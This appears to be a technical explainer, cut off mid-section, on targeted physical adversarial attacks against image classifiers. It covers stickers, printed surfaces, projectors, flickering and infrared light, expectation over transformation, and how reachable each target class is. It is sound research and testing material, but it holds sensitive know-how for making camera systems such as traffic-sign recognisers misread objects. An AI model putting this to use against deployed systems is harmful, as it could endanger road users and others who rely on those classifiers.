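# Which target classes physical adversarial attacks on image classifiers can reach, with light, print and stickers

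## Targeted attacks in the physical world

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack changes the input so that the classifier returns a wrong label, even though a person would still name the object correctly. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the object or the light falling on it, or places something in front of the camera's lens. The classifier then receives an ordinary photograph, and the attacker never edits the image file. An attack is targeted if it must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

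NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes targeted physical attacks as evasion because they act on a trained model in use, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt its training. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) reviewed 94 physical attacks on tasks from traffic-sign recognition to depth estimation in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. They noted that most research still dealt with edited image files, because a physical attack also has to survive spatial distortion, changing light and the limits of cameras.

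### From pixels to a label

A colour picture *h* pixels high and *w* pixels wide enters the network as a list *x* of 3*hw* numbers, each between 0 and 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes a logit *Z(x)ᵢ* for every class *i*, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

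$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier reports the class with the highest score. The scores only rank the classes on a fixed list, although people usually read them as probabilities. A photograph of something not on the list therefore still gets a label from it. The source class is the classifier's correct label for the unaltered object, and the target class is the specific wrong label the attacker wants.

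An adversarial perturbation is a change *δ* to an image *x* that makes the reported class of *x + δ* wrong while the picture stays close to the original. For edited files, "close" usually means a cap on the number of altered pixels, on the Euclidean distance between the two images or on the largest change to any one value. Physical attackers sometimes drop the cap. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) uses a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice, so the change in the image need not be small. The lamp, its controller and the camera limit the attack instead.

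### Any wrong class, or one wrong class

Attackers look for a perturbation by pushing a loss function up or down. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score of a class *y*: *ℓ(x, y) = −log F(x)ᵧ*. It is near zero when the class has a score near 1, and it grows as the score falls. An untargeted attack maximises the loss of the source class, and a targeted attack minimises the loss of the target class:

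$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\, y_{\text{source}}) \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\, y_{\text{target}})$$

Take a classifier with only three classes, a photograph of a stop sign, and "speed limit 45" as the target. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Logits (stop, yield, limit 45) | Scores | Loss of stop | Loss of limit 45 | Reported class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
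| Unaltered | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | 0.24 | 3.24 | stop |
| Perturbation A | 3.0, 3.5, 1.0 | 0.359, 0.592, 0.049 | 1.02 | 3.02 | yield |
| Perturbation B | 3.0, 1.0, 3.5 | 0.359, 0.049, 0.592 | 1.02 | 0.52 | limit 45 |
| Perturbation C | 2.0, 3.5, 3.0 | 0.122, 0.547, 0.331 | 2.10 | 1.10 | yield |

A and B have the same untargeted loss, since both cut the score of "stop" to 0.359, but their targeted losses differ. The table also suggests one reason targeted attacks are harder. "Yield" starts 1.5 logits behind "stop", and "speed limit 45" starts 3.0 behind. An untargeted attacker can aim for "yield", while an attacker targeting "speed limit 45" has to close the larger gap and also keep the score of "yield" down.

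*Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) combines the two aims by maximising the loss of the source class minus the loss of the target class. With cross-entropy, the softmax denominator cancels, leaving the target's logit minus the source's, which is 0.5 for B and 1.0 for C. C therefore scores higher than B but still fails, because a third class has a higher logit than both the source and the target. With a thousand classes, any of the other 998 could cause this failure.

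Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack amounts to a quicker (and often less accurate) way of trying every target and keeping the nearest. So for the same set of photographs, the untargeted success rate can't be lower than the targeted one. The gap can be wide. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug that caused the classifier to mislabel the mug in every photograph, but as the target class in only 71.4% of them.

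How an attacker minimises the loss depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate how changing each pixel would change each class's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read its outputs. In the black-box setting of *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), those outputs include the score of every class.

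### From the design to the photograph

Suppose an attacker has a pattern that works perfectly on the computer. Several things will alter it before it reaches the classifier.

Printers cannot make every colour, and they get some of the others wrong. Eykholt and colleagues therefore add a penalty to their loss for each colour in the design. The penalty is the product of that colour's distances from all the printable colours, so it is zero for a colour the printer can make. *TRAP* (2026), a study of printed patches against models that control robots, found that a patch designed purely on the computer generally stops working once printed. The researchers photographed a printed board of reference colours and trained a small network to predict how each digital colour would come out.

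Light has the same problem in a different form. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, write down what happens to a pattern **f** from a projector on its way to the captured image **g**:

$$\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{V}\,\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here *M* is the projector's response, which is not proportional to the signal it receives. **V** holds a 3×3 matrix for each pixel that describes how the surface at that point mixes and reflects red, green and blue. The offset **b** is the background light. When a pattern was projected without correction for these terms, the classifier still output the source class.

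Lamps add their own errors. Sayles and colleagues list three for their coloured LEDs: the red, green and blue elements differ in brightness, pure red light also registers in the camera's green and blue channels, and cameras apply proprietary colour correction. Ambient light also contributes to every pixel, so the attacker controls a smaller share of the image as the surroundings get brighter.

The camera's position also matters, because a change of angle skews the pattern and a greater distance reduces the number of pixels it covers. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed perturbations of traffic signs and found that success held up across viewing angles but fell as the camera moved away. The signs were A4 prints, much smaller than real ones, so the distances at which the attack weakened probably don't apply to full-size signs. The sensor may not pick up very faint changes. The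 attacker also can't alter the background, as they could when editing an image file.

Exposure time, finally, matters most for light that varies quickly. During a long exposure the sensor averages the variation away.

### Expectation over transformation

A pattern that works in one photograph often fails in the next, taken a step to the left. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. They optimise the perturbation for its average effect over many simulated photographs:

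$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the original image or surface pattern and *x′* is the altered one. Each transformation *t* represents one way of taking the photograph, and the attacker draws it from the distribution *T*. The first term is the negative of the targeted loss above. The second term penalises the visible difference *d*, measured after the transformation because the camera would record the transformed versions, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

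The optimiser estimates the average by sampling, because it can't be computed exactly. At each step it draws a batch of transformations, scores the altered pattern under each, and adjusts the pattern to improve the mean score. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used random rescalings, rotations, shifts, brightness changes and noise. For solid objects, *t* wraps the pattern around a 3D model and renders it from a random pose, with 40 views per batch. For objects they meant to print, they added camera noise, lighting variations and colour errors in each channel.

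A wider range of conditions in *T* generally requires a larger perturbation. Because the method optimises an average, a pattern can score well overall and still fail from a particular side. *T* is also only an estimate of real-world conditions. Eykholt and colleagues argued that purely synthetic transformations can miss physical effects, so they added real photographs of signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Sayles and colleagues had to average over the unknown delay between the lamp's flicker and the moment the camera starts to record, which is unnecessary for printed objects.

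### Kinds of physical change

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) sorts physical attacks into patches, 3D textures and changing light. A finer division helps show which classes an attack can reach, because each method can produce only certain changes to the captured image, which together make up its perturbation set.

- Printed surfaces. The attacker covers the whole face of an object with a printed copy that carries the perturbation, or manufactures the object with the pattern already on it. Almost every point of the surface is free to change, within the accuracy of the printer.

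- Stickers on objects. These change only part of the surface, but can change it strongly. The attacker picks their place and shape as well as their colours, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs to pass for graffiti.

- Translucent layers on the lens. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field's first decade, treats these separately from stickers on objects, since they leave the object alone. Li and colleagues put small printed dots in front of the camera, which show up as faint blurred spots at the same place in every picture. Fine detail is out of reach.

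- Projected patterns. A projector throws a coloured image onto the object, with nearly the precision of single pixels. How much of it survives depends on the surface, and people nearby can see it.

- Flickering light. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, meaning that they expose the picture row by row, so a lamp that changes colour during the exposure leaves horizontal stripes. The human eye sees steady light. The perturbation set contains stripes in a limited range of translucent colours and nothing else.

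- Infrared light. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and in the picture it shows up as a shift in colour, strongest in the red channel. Zimmer and colleagues shine it through a patterned film. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, have since built a near-infrared display whose content the attacker can change remotely.

- Lasers. A laser puts a spot, a line or a simple figure on the object, in visible or infrared light, and leaves the attacker few quantities to adjust. Zimmer and colleagues blame this small choice for the fact that earlier infrared laser attacks were untargeted. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one attack in which a trained agent aims laser patterns at traffic signs in real time.

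### The lists of classes

How hard a target class is to reach also depends on the classifier's other classes. Most of the experiments use three datasets.

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs arranged by WordNet, a dictionary that orders concepts into a hierarchy. Attack papers normally use the 1,000 classes of its annual recognition challenge, which has about 1.2 million training images. The organisers chose the classes so that none is a subcategory of another (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The classes are unevenly spread across subjects, with 120 of them being dog breeds, so a target class can be very similar to the source class or unrelated to it.

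The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,840 images in 43 classes. Many of the classes look alike by design, and speed limits make up about a third of the images. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues found that, without any attack, classifiers that misread a speed limit or a triangular danger sign mostly took it for another sign in the same group, with the same shape but a different number or icon.

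LISA is the American counterpart. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 sign types, with 7,855 annotated signs on 6,610 video frames. Some types have few examples, so Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common. (For their GTSRB classifier they replaced the German stop signs with American ones from LISA, because they had no German sign to attack.)

An attacker who picks a wrong class at random has 999 to choose from on ImageNet, 42 on GTSRB and 16 on the shortened LISA list, so neither success rates nor misses are directly comparable across the three. An altered Right Turn sign was not classified as the target, Stop, in four views, and in three of those it was classified as Added Lane, another warning sign.

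## What makes a target class achievable

A given lamp, projector or sticker may be able to produce all 999 wrong classes on the ImageNet list, a handful of them, or none. The achievable set contains the ones it can produce. For an object *o* with source class *s*, it is

$$A_\tau=\Big\{\,t\neq s\;:\;\text{some } p\in P \text{ satisfies } \Pr_{c\sim D}\big[\,C(I(o,p,c))=t\,\big]\ \ge\ \tau\,\Big\}$$

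*P* is the perturbation set, and *p* is one member of it, such as the effect of one sticker design. The capture conditions *c* cover distance, angle, ambient light and exposure, and *D* is their distribution. *I(o, p, c)* is the resulting photograph, *C* gives the class the classifier assigns to it, and *τ* is the success rate the attacker requires.

The attacker may use a different *p* for each target, but each *p* has to work across the conditions. This requirement fits a sticker, which stays the same from one photograph to the next. An attacker who can retune a lamp for every photograph has an easier task, because they can choose a different *p* for each set of conditions.

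A larger *P* can only add classes to the set, and a higher *τ* can only remove them. (If *τ* is 0.5 or less, one perturbation can put two classes in the set by producing each in half the photographs.) Narrower conditions usually add classes, since a demonstration at one distance in a dark room leaves out the photographs in which the attack is most likely to fail. Changing the object or classifier can add or remove classes. For example, Gnanasambandam and colleagues found that their projector could make a wider range of changes to a basketball than to an apple, which reflects the light.

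One working perturbation proves that a target class is achievable. A failed search is much weaker evidence that a class is unachievable, because a better search might have succeeded. Carlini and Wagner similarly note that an attack can only put an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof, which is substantially harder.

Without physical limits, an attack can probably reach almost every target class. Carlini and Wagner edited image files directly and targeted every wrong class, or 100 randomly drawn ones on ImageNet. Their attacks succeeded every time, even for the hardest target. So if a physical attack can't reach some class, the limits of the physical method are the first explanation to check.

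### Wrong direction or too little strength

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the attacker controls two quantities, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. The logits are 2 for the source class, 1 + 2*a* for class A and 1 + 2*b* for class B. The classifier outputs the class with the highest logit.

| What the method allows | Can it produce A? | Can it produce B? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* free | Yes: *a* = 1, *b* = −1 gives 2, 3, −1 | Yes: *a* = −1, *b* = 1 gives 2, −1, 3 |
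| *b* always equal to *a*/2 | Yes, once *a* exceeds 0.5 | No, at any strength |
| *b* = *a*/2, and *a* at most 0.4 after capture | No: A gets at most 1.8 | No |
| *a* and *b* free, each at most 0.4 after capture | No: A gets at most 1.8 | No: B gets at most 1.8 |

In the second row, the method ties the two quantities together, as a lamp might if it can't add red to one part of an object without adding some everywhere. B's logit becomes 1 + *a*, which is below A's 1 + 2*a* when *a* is positive and below the source's 2 when *a* is zero or negative. B therefore never has the highest logit, even with no limit on *a*. At *a* = 10, for example, the logits for the source, A and B are 2, 21 and 11, so the classifier outputs A.

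So B fails in the second row because the method pushes in the wrong direction, and A fails in the third because the push is too weak. The remedies differ. A brighter lamp or darker surroundings could bring A back, but B needs a method that can move *b* separately. The failed photographs often differ too. An attack that is too weak leaves the source class in place, whereas a strong one in the wrong direction tends to produce some other wrong class. The Right Turn sign that became Added Lane instead of Stop looks more like a failure of direction. (A poor search for the pattern could have the same effect.)

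The example also shows that whether a class is achievable depends on the lighting conditions and on *τ*. Suppose that *b* is still *a*/2, the attacker aims for *a* = 1, and ambient light multiplies that value by a factor spread evenly between 0.25 and 1. The classifier reports A whenever the factor exceeds 0.5, which happens in two thirds of the photographs, so A is achievable at *τ* = 0.5 but not at *τ* = 0.8. If the attacker waits for dusk and the factor stays above 0.5, A is achievable at any *τ*.

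With a different object, the source's logit might be 3.5, and A would be unreachable even at full strength. With a different classifier, B's logit might be 1 + 6*b*, which equals 1 + 3*a*. B would then have the highest logit once *a* exceeded a third, and A would become the impossible target. An affinity target is a class, like A in the original example, towards which the perturbation type already tends to push the object.

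*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) studies attacks on two-class classifiers in which the attacker is restricted to a subspace *V*, meaning all the combinations of some fixed set of changes. The gradient at an image is the direction in which a small change alters the classifier's output fastest. The paper measures how much of this direction lies within *V*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this alignment is 0, no change within *V* brings the image closer to the boundary between the classes. Otherwise, as long as the boundary is roughly flat, the change needed to reach it is the image's shortest distance to the boundary divided by the alignment, so halving the alignment doubles the change needed.

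With only two classes, though, no third class can outscore the target. In the example above, B's logit rises with *a*, so alignment with B isn't zero, but B loses because A's logit rises faster.

### What the theory of restricted perturbations predicts

How much strength does an attacker lose by being able to make only some changes? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, answered this for subspaces chosen at random. An image consists of *d* numbers, and the attacker can use only a random subspace with *m* dimensions. If *r*\* is the smallest change that alters the label when every direction is available, and *r*\*ₛ is the smallest within the subspace, then

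$$\|r^*_S\|_2\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

The square root arises because a random subspace with *m* of the *d* dimensions captures, on average, *m*/*d* of the squared length of any fixed vector, and therefore about √(*m*/*d*) of its length. When the vector is the gradient, that fraction is the alignment, so an attacker limited to the subspace needs a change about √(*d*/*m*) times larger than one who can use every dimension. With 1% of the dimensions, the change must be about 10 times larger, which may still be too small to notice. With a single random direction on an ImageNet picture, it must be about 400 times larger.

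The result assumes that the boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues checked it on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. Even when the changes were limited to 1% of the dimensions, the measured changes were on average only 4 to 10% larger than the formula predicts.

This result mostly concerns untargeted attacks. The proof for more than two classes leaves out any class whose boundary with the source class is distant or doesn't exist, and those classes are likely to be the hardest targets. A version for a single named class compares that class only with the source, so the classifier could still choose a third class. In one illustration, an image of a cauliflower was altered along one random direction, within ten random dimensions, and without restriction. The classifier labelled all three versions "artichoke", though smaller subspaces required larger and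 more visible changes.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) extended the measurements to other ways of limiting attack strength, again for untargeted attacks. On an ImageNet classifier, success fell sharply only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the dimensions. When the limit caps the change to any one value, halving the number of dimensions has the same effect as halving the cap. When the limit is on Euclidean distance, halving the number of dimensions has the same effect as dividing the limit by √2, as in the formula above.

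*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measures the size of a target class's region, which is the set of inputs to which the network gives that class a score above some threshold, usually 50%. The researchers take a photograph of some other class, pick a random slice of the input space that passes through it, and search the slice for an input in the target's region. They repeat this with slices of more and more dimensions. In ordinary space, a plane and a line usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines usually miss. By the same reasoning, if a slice needs *m* dimensions to meet the region reliably, the region has an effective dimension of about *d* − *m*, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input space.

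The regions were very large. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, each picture consisting of 3,072 numbers. For a well-trained network, all ten regions had an effective dimension above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random dimensions were enough to reach any class. When Fort and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks, the attacker needed more dimensions. For small groups of networks, the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

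An attacker with more than 72 controls can't necessarily reach every class, so a lamp with 100 adjustable quantities may still be unable to reach some.

- Fort and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change. A class region may be easy to meet somewhere in a slice and still lie far beyond what a lamp or a printer can do.

- A random subspace contains a little of every direction, so it gives each class some chance. A physical method may have plenty of some directions and none of others. A flickering lamp that produces only horizontal stripes can't draw a vertical edge, however many stripes it has.

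- If a subspace contains a change, it also contains the opposite change. A projector can add light to a surface but can't take away the daylight already on it.

- The slices pass through a single digital image. A physical perturbation has to survive changes of distance, angle and light, and the theory has no counterpart to *τ*.

The error can also go the other way, because attackers don't choose their subspace at random. Godfrey and colleagues point out that most attacks restricted to a subspace use one chosen more carefully than those in their own experiments. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a small subspace built from the classifier's gradients can do far better than a random one of the same size. Highly structured perturbations can also work. Fawzi and colleagues built one entirely from shifted and resized copies of three words, using less than half a percent of the dimensions, and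 the hidden text still changed the label to "pineapple", although they hadn't chosen that class as a target. I think the number of adjustable quantities is a weak guide to whether an attack can reach a named target, and the directions they cover matter more.

### One pixel, any colour

In the extreme case, an attacker can change only one pixel, but to any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tested this on digital CIFAR-10 pictures in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their search keeps 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, recombines them, and retains the ones that raise the target class's score. They attacked 500 pictures on each of three networks, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

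On the first network, 19.8% of these targeted attacks succeeded, an average of just under two wrong classes per picture. About 31% of the pictures couldn't be pushed into any wrong class, while one picture of a dog could be pushed into all nine. The pictures came from a version of the dataset with added noise, and some were misclassified before the attack. On clean pictures that the networks had classified correctly, and with a shorter search, the targeted success rate was 3.6 to 6.0%.

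Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* and drew heat maps of the number of successes for each pair of source and target classes. On VGG-16, a widely used network, one pixel often turned a dog into a cat but hardly ever into a ship, which was among the hardest targets for that network. Birds were hard to reach on the all-convolutional network and trucks on Network in Network, so how hard a class is to reach depends on the classifier. Direction also matters within a pair. Su and colleagues found that ships often became aeroplanes but the reverse was rare.

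| Network | Targeted success, 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 2.9% | 13.1% | 16.8% |
| Network in Network | 5.9% | 30.6% | 38.6% |
| VGG-16 | 22.8% | 68.1% | 70.8% |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a one-pixel attack could already set its pixel to any colour, so the gains came from being able to change more pixels. They also tested restricting where the pixel could be. On VGG-16, targeted one-pixel attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time when the pixel had to be on the object and 8.8% when it had to be in the background. This slightly favours physical attackers, who can usually reach only the object.

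Blank areas in a heat map don't prove that a target is impossible, because the search tries only tens of thousands of the about 17 billion combinations of position and colour that a 32 by 32 picture allows.

### Success rates and the number of achievable classes

Most experiments report a targeted success rate, and it is easy to read this as the share of classes that the attack can reach. The two can be very different. Take a list with 999 wrong classes and these invented cases:

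| How often each target works | Targets tested | Reported success rate | Achievable classes at *τ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets work 80% of the time, the rest never | Those 10 | 80% | 10 |
| 10 targets work 80% of the time, the rest never | Random ones | about 0.8% | 10 |
| Every target works a third of the time | Random ones | about 33% | 0 |
| A third of the targets always work, the rest never | Random ones | about 33% | 333 |

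The first two rows describe the same attack, but the reported rates differ by a factor of 100 because the targets were picked differently. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies pick targets either at random or using the classifier's own scores, and that classes similar to the true one are easier to reach. An experiment that tests only similar classes will therefore tend to produce a high rate, but it reveals little about the other classes.

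In the last two rows, even a fair random sample can't settle the matter if the experimenter reports only the average. Suppose the average over all targets is *r*. The share *q* of targets that work at least as often as *τ* can then lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big)\;\le\; q\;\le\;\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{r}{\tau}\Big)$$

With an average success rate of *r* = 0.33 across target classes and a threshold of *τ* = 0.8, anywhere from none to 41% of the classes could reach the threshold. Even an average of 90% guarantees only that half the targets reach 80%. Reporting the rate for each target separately would remove this uncertainty but would make the table longer.

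Even if an attack fails on every target tested, other classes may still be achievable. Suppose an experimenter tries 50 random targets and none works. If a share *q* of all classes were achievable, and the attack always succeeded on an achievable class, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 6%, so at the usual 95% confidence, nearly 60 classes on the ImageNet list could still be achievable. If the attack works on an achievable class only 80% of the time and the experimenter takes one photograph of each target, the bound rises to a little over 7%. Lowering it to 1% would take roughly 260 random targets without a success, even if the attack always worked on achievable classes. The German traffic-sign list has only 42 wrong classes, so the experimenter could test them all.

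Testing every target with only a few photographs of each can make some targets look achievable by luck. A target with a true success rate of 50% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in at least 8 of 10 photographs. If all 999 ImageNet targets had that rate, around 55 would appear to meet *τ* = 0.8, so an experimenter would need to photograph the apparent successes again before counting them.

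## Choosing a target and measuring its distance from the true class

Trying all 999 wrong classes as targets for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs takes almost a million attacks. Testers therefore usually try one or two targets per photograph and pick them by a rule. An attacker who wants one particular mistake has less choice of target, but can use the same rules to estimate how hard it will be to produce.

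### Random targets, and the easiest and hardest

If each photograph's target is picked at random, with every wrong class equally likely, the average result over many photographs estimates the average over all wrong classes. On ImageNet, a random target is usually unrelated to the true class. Even for a photograph of a dog, only 12% of the wrong classes are other dog breeds.

Carlini and Wagner call this the average case. They also attack with every wrong class as the target, and report the easiest target to reach as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. These targets are known only after running the attacks, so the two cases show the range of difficulty but don't help an attacker choose a target. On ImageNet, however, they sampled only 100 targets, so their worst case there is slightly too easy. The hardest of 100 random targets is, on average, about the tenth hardest on the full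 list.

On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the size of the change they needed depended heavily on the target:

| What the attack keeps small | Untargeted | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of altered pixels | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The paper labels the last column "least likely", although its text describes the worst of the sampled targets. Reaching the hardest target requires changing about 100 times as many pixels as an untargeted attack, but the largest change to any pixel is only 2.5 times as big. How much the choice of target matters therefore depends on what limits the attack, and also on the search method. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, always succeeded when untargeted but reached 2% of average targets and none of the hardest.

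### The classifier's own scores

An attacker who can read the classifier's scores can rank the wrong classes for a given photograph. The most likely wrong class has the second-highest score. The least likely has the lowest, so an attacker who targets it must close the largest gap between logits.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared three kinds of target class on 100 photographs, in a black-box attack on the DenseNet-121 network. The top class had an average score of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.08. Attacks that targeted the runner-up always succeeded and needed 1.02 queries on average. Targets supplied with a benchmark, whose scores were already close to zero, took 1.64 queries and also never failed. For the least likely class, success dropped to 97% and the average rose to 2.20 queries. Less likely targets were harder to reach, as expected, but the differences are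 small for an attack this strong.

In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Litman and Hajaj (2026) measured how the attack strength needed to reach a target class changes with the class's rank. They wanted pictures for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, that would fool a classifier without looking noisy to people. They increased the strength of the attack in steps until the network classified the picture as the target. On EfficientNet-B7, this took an average of 1.9 steps for the most likely wrong class, 3.4 for the tenth most likely and 5.4 for the hundredth. The number of steps rose just as steadily on four other convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, a newer design that compares all parts of the picture with each other, it rose from 1.7 to 4.1 by the tenth class and changed little after that.

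On three of the five convolutional networks, a random target took fewer steps to reach than the class ranked 100th, even though a random target typically ranks around 500th and so should be harder. The scores seem to sort the likely classes well and the unlikely ones poorly, perhaps because the tiny scores are nearly equal.

Litman and Hajaj also tried choosing targets based on which classes a network often confuses. They counted how often classes appeared together among the five highest scores for the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, then targeted the class that appeared tenth most often with the source class. On EfficientNet-B7, the attack took 2.9 steps with these targets, compared with 4.8 for random targets.

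How testers choose target classes can change whether a defence appears to work. When Litman and Hajaj retrained MobileNetV2 on adversarial pictures in five rounds, the number of steps needed to reach a random target rose from 43 after the first round to 62 after the fifth, but for targets chosen by score it rose only from 21 to 24. A tester who used only random targets would conclude that the retraining was working and miss that it had almost no benefit against targets chosen by score.

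Rules that choose a target from the classifier's scores give a different target for each photograph, often for unclear reasons. A class may be "least likely" because of something in the background, for example. Filus and Cruz-Duarte's *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* argues that this makes such rules unsuitable for benchmarks, where every network should be tested on the same targets. That requirement doesn't apply to an attacker working with one object and one classifier.

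### Distance in meaning

WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's classes, allows a tester to fix targets without a classifier. Its nouns form a tree that runs from "entity" down to single breeds and models. Wu-Palmer similarity compares the depth of two classes with the depth of their most specific shared ancestor:

$$\text{WUP}(a,b)=\frac{2\times\text{depth}(\text{shared ancestor})}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}$$

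*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) gives the full paths of three classes, counting "entity" as depth 1. "Golden retriever" is at depth 18 and "garbage truck" is at depth 12. The last node their paths share is "whole", at depth 4, so their similarity is 2 × 4 / (18 + 12) = 0.27. Two retriever breeds, both at depth 18, share the parent "retriever" at depth 17, so their similarity is 2 × 17 / (18 + 18) = 0.94.

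"Coral reef" is at depth 8, and its most specific shared ancestor with the garbage truck is "object", at depth 3. Its similarity to the truck is 6/20 = 0.30, which is higher than the dog's, even though the dog shares a more specific ancestor, "whole", with the truck. The dog scores lower because WordNet divides dogs very finely, and the extra levels increase the denominator.

The measure has other practical problems. Many distant classes have the same similarity, so the "farthest" class can depend on how the software breaks ties. Someone also has to match each class to the right dictionary entry. Filus and colleagues found that the default entry for "plate" was the home plate of a baseball field, but the pictures showed dishes.

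A language model avoids the tree. It turns a class name into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with related uses. The tester compares two embeddings *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Filus and Cruz-Duarte did this with BERT and TinyLLAMA, which were trained on text alone, and with CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. The similarities vary continuously, so ties are rare, and nobody has to match entries by hand. Ambiguous names remain a problem. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", the bird and the machine, and a model given only the name produces the same embedding for both.

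### Distance in the network's weights

The weights in a classifier's last layer provide a measure of how similar two classes are. This layer turns a list of features *h* into logits, usually by *Zᵢ = Wᵢ · h + bᵢ*, where *Wᵢ* is a list of weights for class *i* and *bᵢ* is a constant. If two classes have similar weights, most features that raise one logit also raise the other. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) therefore uses the cosine between *Wᵢ* and *Wⱼ* to measure visual similarity.

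A simplified case shows why nearby targets should be easier. Suppose that all the weight lists have the same length, the constants are zero, and the photograph's features point exactly along the source's weights, with length *r*. If the cosine between source and target is *c*, the features must move by at least

$$r\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

before the target's logit draws level with the source's. At *c* = 0.9 this is 0.22*r*, and at *c* = 0 it is 0.71*r*.

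On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, Mopuri and colleagues found cosines from about −0.25 upwards, with 95% of them below 0.1. In the simplified case, those 95% of pairs would need a move of between 0.67*r* and 0.79*r*, so nearly all targets would be about equally hard and only a few would be much easier. Real targets differ more than this. The formula leaves out the earlier layers, which determine how easily a change in the picture can move the features, and any third class that might score higher than the target.

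Filus and Cruz-Duarte build on an earlier method of this kind, *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks* (Filus and Domańska, 2024), which uses either the network's weights or WordNet to pick the nearest and farthest class for each source class. *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (2023), the code release from the Polish research institute iitis, describes the weights as "learned visual similarity" and the WordNet measures as semantic.

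The drawback of using weights to measure distance is that each network has its own. Mopuri and colleagues found close agreement between four networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 (a variance of about 0.0006) for a typical pair. Filus and Cruz-Duarte still consider the differences too large for a common measure. Both could be right, since a difference of 0.025 hardly affects which classes are nearest but could easily reorder the many distant ones.

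| Rule | What the tester needs | Is the target fixed for each source class? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The list of classes | Only if drawn once per class |
| Best and worst case | An attack on every target | No |
| Most and least likely | The scores for each photograph | No |
| Usual confusions | The scores for many photographs | Yes, for one network |
| Last-layer weights | The network's weights | Yes, for one network |
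| Wu-Palmer | A WordNet entry for each class | Yes, for all networks |
| Embeddings of names | A language model | Yes, for all networks |

### Nearest and farthest targets compared

Filus and Cruz-Duarte used Wu-Palmer similarity and the three language models to pick a nearest and a farthest target for every ImageNet class. They ran five digital attacks against MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2B0 and ResNet50V2, using a standard set of pictures from a 2017 competition.

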